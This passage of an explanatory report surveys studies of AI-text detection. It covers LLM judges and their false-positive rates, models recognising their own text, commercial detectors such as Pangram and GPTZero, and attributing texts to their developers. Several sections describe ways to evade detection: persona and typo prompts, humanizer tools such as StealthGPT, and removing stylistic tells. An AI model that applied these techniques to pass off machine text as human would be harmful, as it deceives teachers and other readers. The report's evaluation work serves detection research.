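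When GPT-4o had to tell its own texts from human ones, its accuracy was 0.734 and its F1 was 0.773. Assuming equal numbers of human and AI texts, these scores imply that it caught about 91% of the AI texts but also wrongly flagged about 44% of the human ones. The same calculation gives a false-positive rate of about 55% for Llama 3.3. Qwen2.5 72B flagged only about 4% of human texts but caught almost no AI text.

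Some of the newest judges would also be risky to rely on. Claude Opus 4.7 was 96% accurate but flagged about 6% of the human texts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged at most 0.3%. Their accuracies differ by only three points, but a school that used Claude would accuse at least twenty times as many innocent students as one that used Gemini.

Yuan and colleagues also examined the reasons six of the judges gave for their verdicts on 120 AI texts and 20 human texts. The judges often cited the same feature in support of opposite conclusions. In a piece by Mixtral on the "true essence of a city", Mixtral itself cited the sensory details and personal memories as signs of lived experience. GPT-5.5 described them as familiar travel phrases and a decorative anecdote, and correctly labelled the text machine-written.

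Regular structure tended to lead judges to the right answer. GPT-4o mentioned structure in 91% of its explanations when it caught an AI text and in 33% when it missed one. Specific details more often misled the older judges, which tended to cite them as evidence of a human author. These counts come from keyword searches, and a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its verdict. No AI text got a unanimous verdict, because GPT-3.5 called all 120 human and GPT-5.5 called them all machine-written.

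### Whether models recognise their own text

In the larger grid, none of the fifteen models had its highest F1 on its own texts, though a model might be expected to detect these especially well because the wording should match its usual output. Ji and colleagues had reported that five of the six models they tested did have their highest F1 on their own texts. Five researchers worked on both studies, and the later paper suggests that the earlier result was accidental or contained errors.

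For a fairer test, Yuan and colleagues compared each judge's accuracy on its own texts with its average on other models of the same generation. The difference was statistically significant for seven judges:

| Judge | Accuracy on its own texts compared with others' |
|---|---|
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | +5.9 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.0 |
| Qwen3.6 Max | +1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.1 |
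| GLM-5.1 | −5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −8.2 |

Four judges were more accurate on their own texts and three were less accurate, so there is no general advantage. These differences can also mislead, because a model whose text is easy for every judge to detect will seem to recognise itself. For example, the grid shows that the other four second-generation judges were more accurate on Llama 3.3's texts than on those of other models, by an average of 4.0 points. Llama's own gain of 3.0 points is therefore no sign of self-recognition.

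The same check explains only part of Gemini's deficit. On Gemini's texts, the other third-generation judges lost an average of 1.4 points, while Gemini lost 5.1. Gemini may be slightly worse at detecting its own writing, although MiMo V2.5 Pro lost even more, about 8 points. Watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that some companies add to their models' text, probably don't explain the differences, because Yuan and colleagues could not confirm one for any of the models as they used them.

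In *Know Thyself?* (2025), Bai and colleagues tested whether ten models could recognize their own writing, which is a different task from detecting AI-written text. Only a few ever named themselves as the author, and when the models had to pick the author from the ten, their answers were close to random. A newer model did better at a broader version of the task. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 could name the company behind 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models.

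St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, attribute some of the conflicting results to differences in how researchers asked the question. They tested up to 21 models and found that models usually recognized their own text better when choosing between two texts than when judging one alone. Models also did better when the texts appeared in the user's message than when they were presented as the model's own earlier replies.

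Much of this apparent recognition came from judgements of quality, because models tended to identify whichever text they rated as better as their own. They were therefore almost always right when the other text came from a much weaker model, and could do worse than chance when it came from a stronger one. After allowing for this, the researchers estimated that most judges would still do somewhat better than chance when comparing two texts from equally strong models.

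A model's internal calculations may also differ for its own text, even if its verdicts don't reflect this. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured how uncertain five post-trained models were about each next word as they read texts by all five. Every model was least uncertain on its own text. In a comparison of model sizes, the effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. An LLM judge that gives only a one-word verdict may make little use of this difference in uncertainty.

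### Student answers and a persona instruction

*Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (Leinonen and Denny, 2026) kept the generator fixed and changed a single sentence of the prompt, whereas the fifteen-model experiment kept the prompts fixed. Leinonen and Denny collected answers from first-year engineering students on a programming course at the University of Auckland. In one question, students reflected on moving from one programming language to another. In a second, they said in one sentence which of two layouts of the same code was easier to read.

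GPT-4o answered each question 100 times with each of three prompts:

- The baseline prompt told it to generate responses to exercises.
- The persona prompt added that the answer should seem like a student's response in an introductory programming course.
- The typo prompt also asked for informal language and many typing errors.

None of the prompts included a real student's answer. For each answer, GPT-4o then gave ten percentage estimates of how likely it was that an LLM had written it, and the researchers averaged them.

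To measure how well these scores separated students from GPT-4o, Leinonen and Denny used Cliff's delta. It compares every student answer with every AI answer:

δ = (pairs where the student scores higher − pairs where the AI scores higher) / all pairs

Suppose two student answers score 60 and 80, and two AI answers score 70 and 90. The student answer scores higher in one of the four pairs and the AI answer in three, so δ is (1 − 3) / 4, or −0.5. A value of −1 means every AI answer looked more like AI than every student answer, and 0 means no separation. A positive value means the student answers tended to look more like AI than the AI answers did. The AUROC is (1 − δ) / 2. The last column below comes from a separate run, in which GPT-4o could answer only yes or no.

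| Question | Author | Cliff's delta | AUROC | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Students | – | – | 16.8% |
| Reflection | GPT-4o, baseline | −0.841 | 0.92 | 63.8% |
| Reflection | GPT-4o, persona | −0.451 | 0.73 | 20.6% |
| Reflection | GPT-4o, typos | −0.131 | 0.57 | 6.2% |
| Short answer | Students | – | – | 66.7% |
| Short answer | GPT-4o, baseline | 0.162 | 0.42 | 30.4% |
| Short answer | GPT-4o, persona | 0.286 | 0.36 | 3.4% |
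| Short answer | GPT-4o, typos | 0.608 | 0.20 | 0.4% |

On the reflection question, the persona instruction moved delta from −0.841 to −0.451. With yes-or-no verdicts, the judge then labelled 21% of GPT-4o's answers and 17% of the students' as AI, so a "yes" was very weak evidence of who had written the answer. Asking a model to sound like a certain kind of writer can therefore make its text much harder for a weak judge to detect, even without samples. When experiments add both samples and an instruction, some of the effect may come from the instruction.

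Length as well as style may explain the change. The baseline reflections averaged 2,329 characters, the persona ones 1,893 and the students' 440. The persona reflections were closer to the students' in both length and tone, and the judge could have responded to either. Limiting all the reflections to the same length would help separate the two effects.

On the short-answer question, the judge labelled two thirds of the students' answers as AI, but only 3% of the persona answers. One student had written "the appropriate spacing between parts of the function makes B easier to read", a correct and impersonal sentence. The persona example from GPT-4o began "In my opinion", and the typo example contained "becoz" and "u". The judge may have treated first-person phrases and informal spellings as signs of a human writer, and their absence as a sign of AI. The usual assumption that longer answers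 come from AI can't explain these results, because GPT-4o's answers were two to three times as long as the students'.

Some of the student answers may also have been AI-written. The paper does not give the year of the course, and a few students could have used ChatGPT if it had been released by then. That would make the judge look less accurate than it was, but it could hardly account for two thirds of the short answers.

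The persona instruction made almost no difference on the same course's two programming exercises. Cliff's delta stayed at −0.47 on one and went from −0.70 to −0.67 on the other. Asking for beginners' mistakes and poor style made the code easier to detect on the first exercise and harder on the second.

GPT-4o was the only judge, and its false-positive rate varied with the type of text: 17% on the reflections, 67% on the short answers and about 44% on the human texts in the fifteen-model grid. Newer judges are far more accurate in general, but nobody has tested them on these student answers, so it is unknown whether a persona instruction would mislead them too.

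## Tests in which detectors score almost perfectly

GPT-4o did poorly at judging student answers, but the best detectors made almost no mistakes in two large evaluations, from August 2025 and December 2026. These results are the strongest evidence that detection works. However, nearly all the prompts that the two evaluations describe are plain instructions without samples of human writing.

### An audit of commercial detectors

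Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an old RoBERTa detector trained on text by GPT-2. The two economists declare no financial interest in the results. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020:

| Genre | Human passages | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 200 | 80 |
| Restaurant reviews | 100 | 133 |
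| Blog posts | 200 | 199 |
| News articles | 300 | 460 |
| Résumés | 192 | 790 |
| Novel excerpts | 1,000 | 967 |

GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage, which gave 7,968 AI passages.

The paper's appendix prints a single prompt, which contains no examples. It tells the model to "write an original passage" on a given topic at a given length, and to be clear and "human-like" without copying specific texts. The heading above the prompt mentions only GPT-3.5, which the researchers also tested. The body of the paper describes the prompt a little differently, as directing the model to reflect the substance and arguments of the human passage.

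The printed examples suggest how the two descriptions fit together. One human article reports that the North Dakota Senate rejected a bill on cultural training by 20 votes to 26. Both Claude versions give the same count, so the "topic" must have included some details. But Claude Sonnet 4's version names the sponsor as Senator Maria Rodriguez, while the article names Richard Marcellais, so the model probably wasn't given the article itself and so had no human prose to imitate.

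AI text from such a prompt can be easy to recognise. When the original was a blogger's joke about people with dwarfism, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write one and offered other wordplay, and the paper prints this refusal as the AI passage. Jabarian and Imas say they matched the human and AI texts on length, vocabulary and readability, but their figures show a close match only on length. The human Amazon reviews have an average reading level of about US seventh grade, while Gemini's are between ninth and tenth grade and Claude Sonnet 4's are at a level usually associated with college.

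Another problem is that some of the old novels in the corpus have no full stops, which a detector could use to identify them as human-written. Novels make up half of the corpus, and Pangram made no mistakes on them when the researchers tuned its threshold.

### Errors by detector and generator

For their main results, Jabarian and Imas gave each detector the threshold that, on each genre in their own corpus, produced the largest difference between the share of AI passages caught and the share of human passages flagged. With these thresholds, Pangram missed 11 of the 7,968 AI passages (0.14%) and flagged at most 0.75% of the human passages in any genre. GPTZero missed 1.4% of the AI passages.

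Six of Pangram's 11 misses were on text by Gemini, including two of Gemini's 100 restaurant reviews. That 2% was Pangram's highest miss rate in any genre, though with so few reviews the true rate could be from about 0.6% to 7%. GPTZero and Originality.ai also did worst on Gemini's restaurant reviews, missing 7% and 4.5%. The length of the reviews may be part of the reason. In a separate analysis of passages under 50 words, Pangram missed two of Gemini's 30 restaurant reviews, or about 7%. Gemini's reviews, blog posts and news articles were also the closest to human writing in reading level, but four generators are too few to show that this made them harder to detect.

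The tuned thresholds flatter the detectors, because finding them requires knowing who wrote each text. They also differ enormously. A restaurant review counted as AI if Pangram gave it a score of 0.0021 or more, while a novel excerpt needed a score of 1. The paper also gives error rates with the same threshold of 0.5 for every genre:

| Detector | Human passages flagged | GPT-4.1 missed | Claude Opus 4 missed | Claude Sonnet 4 missed | Gemini 2.0 Flash missed |
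|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 16.1% | 37.3% | 18.8% | 2.7% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.7% |

Pangram's misses rose from 11 to about 153, still only 1.9% of the AI passages, and it no longer flagged any human text. GPTZero missed fewer passages than Pangram for three of the four generators, but it flagged some human text as AI. Originality.ai missed more than a third of Claude Opus 4's text but only 3% of Gemini's. The RoBERTa detector caught nearly all the AI text because it labelled nearly everything AI.

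Jabarian and Imas also ran every AI passage through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites AI text to get it past detectors. GPTZero's miss rate on the rewritten passages rose to between 26% and 77%, depending on the genre and generator, while Pangram's never exceeded 5%. A detector can therefore do very well on plainly prompted text and still miss much of it after a user runs it through a humanizer.

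### Policy caps

A threshold of 0.5 doesn't mean the same thing for every detector, since each has its own scoring scale. Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution first set a policy cap, which is a limit on how many false accusations it can tolerate. The institution then adjusts each detector's threshold until its false-positive rate is within the cap, and compares how much AI text the detectors miss.

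Suppose a college tries two detectors on 200 human essays and 200 AI essays:

| Threshold | Detector A: human flagged | Detector A: AI missed | Detector B: human flagged | Detector B: AI missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 24 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

At a threshold of 0.5, detector A misses far fewer AI essays than detector B. But if the college lets a detector flag at most 1% of the human essays, or two of the 200, detector A needs a threshold of 0.9 and misses 30 AI essays. Detector B can use 0.3 and misses only 10, so the college should choose B.

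In the audit, the choice of cap mattered most for GPTZero:

| Cap | Detector | GPT-4.1 missed | Claude Opus 4 missed | Claude Sonnet 4 missed | Gemini 2.0 Flash missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Pangram | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 1% | GPTZero | 0.2% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| 1% | Originality.ai | 3.6% | 13.7% | 5.4% | 0.4% |
| 0.5% | Pangram | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 0.5% | GPTZero | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
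| 0.5% | Originality.ai | 7.2% | 23.0% | 9.6% | 0.8% |

GPTZero flagged 0.7% of human passages at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. Those passages evidently scored as high as AI text, so a threshold high enough to stop flagging them would also have stopped flagging the AI text. With the false positive rate capped at 1%, GPTZero was the second-best detector for three of the four generators, but with a cap of 0.5% it was useless.

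The paper's strictest cap on the false positive rate, 0.01%, is too low to test with 1,992 human passages, because one false positive is already 0.05%. Pangram had that 0.05% rate at the setting that was supposed to meet the cap. It missed 1% to 2% of the AI passages at that setting.

To be 95% sure of meeting a 0.5% cap on false positives, a college would have to test the detector on about 600 essays it knew were written by humans and get no flags. Those essays would also need to resemble the ones the college planned to check, because a threshold set on one kind of writing may flag many more people on another, as Tang and colleagues found with Binoculars.

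### Frontier models and Pangram 4.1

The study by Desai and colleagues is much larger. It pools 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including peer reviews, student essays, news, fiction and academic papers. Models wrote the full text of 16,149 of them. Co-author Bradley Emi works at Pangram Labs, which also supplied credits for the research. Another co-author, John Wieting, works at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini.

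| Detector | Human texts flagged (of 9,687) | Wholly AI texts missed (of 16,149) |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4.1 | 0.00% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.01% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.10% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.10% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.15% | 6.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol caught slightly more AI texts than Pangram 4.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon did, but each flagged about ten human texts as AI.

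General-purpose models became this accurate in just over two years. On the sample of 860 documents, accuracy on the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 75% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. These averages include human drafts that a model had rewritten, which are harder to classify. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly classified 81% of those and 96.5% of the wholly AI texts. The newest judges also scored far above GPT-4o in the fifteen-model grid, so the improvement doesn't depend on one collection of texts.

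Since the datasets are public, some of the documents might have been in the models' training data. To check this, Desai and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on 200 stories from after both models' training cutoffs. Accuracy on the prose was within two points of the figures for older fiction.

The researchers also ran Pangram 4.1 and five language models on 1,000 American news articles from November 2026, whose authorship nobody knows. Pangram labelled 188 of them AI, and Gemini 4 Carbon agreed on only 78% of those. Both detectors caught 97% of the AI texts in the benchmark, so they disagree more on current journalism than those scores would suggest. Some of the 188 articles may be human drafts that a model edited, on which the two could reasonably disagree. Journalists may also use newer models or more elaborate prompts than the benchmark datasets contain.

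Other evaluations of Pangram 4 agree that it rarely flags human text. The company's *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false-positive rate of 0.0041% and a false-negative rate of 0.34%. The false-negative rate in the 24 datasets was about ten times as high. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period, when AI text should have been rare. On a benchmark of non-English text, however, it caught only 71% of the AI text. Desai and colleagues left non-English texts out of their false-positive rates because some might have been machine-translated. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out that Pangram's documentation puts AI translations outside the detector's scope.

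### Naming the company behind a text

If all assistants wrote alike, a detector that knew one of them would know them all. To find out how distinct they are, Desai and colleagues asked five models to name the developer of 2,542 texts by 34 models from 11 companies. The texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Their writers had received a story prompt, a topic and length, or a brief, and no writing samples. The table gives the share of texts for which each model named the right company:

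| Model naming the company | Texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Texts by the other eight companies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% |

Three of the five models were almost always right about texts from the three big companies, whose models must therefore differ in style even when they answer the same plain prompt. According to explanations from Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, GPT hedges its claims and often uses aphorisms, Claude returns to recurring motifs and puts spaces around its dashes, and Gemini strings adjectives together and mixes curly with straight quotation marks. A user could remove some of these signs, such as the mixed quotation marks, without changing any words.

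The scores are high partly because Claude Fable 5.2 readily named the big companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, even for many texts by other companies' models. Only 51% of its "Anthropic" answers and 39% of its "OpenAI" answers were right. It attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude, although it had named Moonshot for 93% of the texts by an earlier version, Kimi K2.5.

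The researchers think distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's output, may explain the change. The new model can pick up the other's style along with its abilities. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of doing this with Claude. The judges also cited Claude-like traits, such as dry wit, much more often in their explanations for Kimi K3's texts than in those for earlier Kimi models. They cited few such traits for most of the other open models they mistook for Claude, so they may have guessed a familiar name in those cases.

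Writing style seems to distinguish companies more than individual models. Claude Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models from 2026, though it may not have known many of their names. A detector trained on one Claude model may therefore work fairly well on the next Claude model and less well on models from a company with a different style. Differences in style between companies could also explain why the hardest generator to detect varied between detectors in Epoch AI's test. All 2,542 texts came from prompts without human samples, so it is unknown whether a company's style remains this recognisable after the model has read several.

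### Few-shot text in the 24 datasets

Nineteen of the 24 datasets contain wholly AI-written text. What their descriptions reveal about the prompts is limited:

| Source of the AI texts | Number | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,321 | A topic and a length |
| StoryScope, two sets | 1,635 | A story prompt |
| "Epoch author imitation" | 297 | Probably five samples by one author |
| Fifteen other datasets | 12,896 | Genre listed, prompt not described |

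Only the Epoch AI dataset, which makes up 1.8% of the AI texts, can be identified as few-shot text, and not with certainty. Its name suggests that its 297 texts are the imitations, but Epoch AI also produced exactly 297 passages from basic prompts. A few of the fifteen other datasets may include exemplars in their prompts, although the list of datasets doesn't indicate this. The two large evaluations overlap because the second reuses part of the first one's corpus.

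Pangram 4.1 has therefore probably scored the same 297 imitations, of which version 3.3.2 missed 10%. But Desai and colleagues give no separate result for them, and readers can't work it out from the overall miss rate. That rate, 3.3% of 16,149 texts, is about 530 misses, which could include all of the imitations or none. If Pangram 4.1 still missed 10% of the imitations, those 30 or so texts would account for less than 0.2 percentage points of its overall miss rate.

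A separate figure would have to be compared carefully with the old one, because the scoring rules differ. Epoch AI counted a "Mixed" verdict as a miss, while Desai and colleagues count a text as caught if Pangram's estimate of the AI share is at least 0.5, with AI-assisted passages given half weight. Some imitations could change from missed to caught under the second rule even if the detector had not improved.

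Pangram's performance on humanized text is a poor guide to how well it detects few-shot text. The company claims that version 4 catches 98.83% of text from 13 humanizers, according to The Decoder (2026). Humanizers rewrite finished text, whereas the examples in a few-shot prompt influence every choice a model makes while writing. In the earlier audit, Pangram missed at most 5% of the humanized passages in any genre, but a later version missed a quarter of the imitations of scientists.

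The December study includes one experiment on imitation without exemplars. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 a Reddit username and the name of a forum, and had it write two comments in that person's style. They then asked the same model, separately, who had written each comment. It named the right person from at least one imitation for 74 (45%) of the 166 accounts that it both claimed to know well and could identify from their real comments. It never did so for accounts that it neither knew nor could identify.

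A model can therefore partly reproduce the style of a writer it knows from memory, and writing samples may help less for these writers than for unknown ones. The prompt told Claude Opus 5.5 to name a human author, so the experiment cannot show whether it would have recognised the comments as AI-written. Running Pangram 4.1 and the frontier models on these comments, and publishing their existing verdicts on Epoch AI's 297 texts, would provide the missing evidence with little work.
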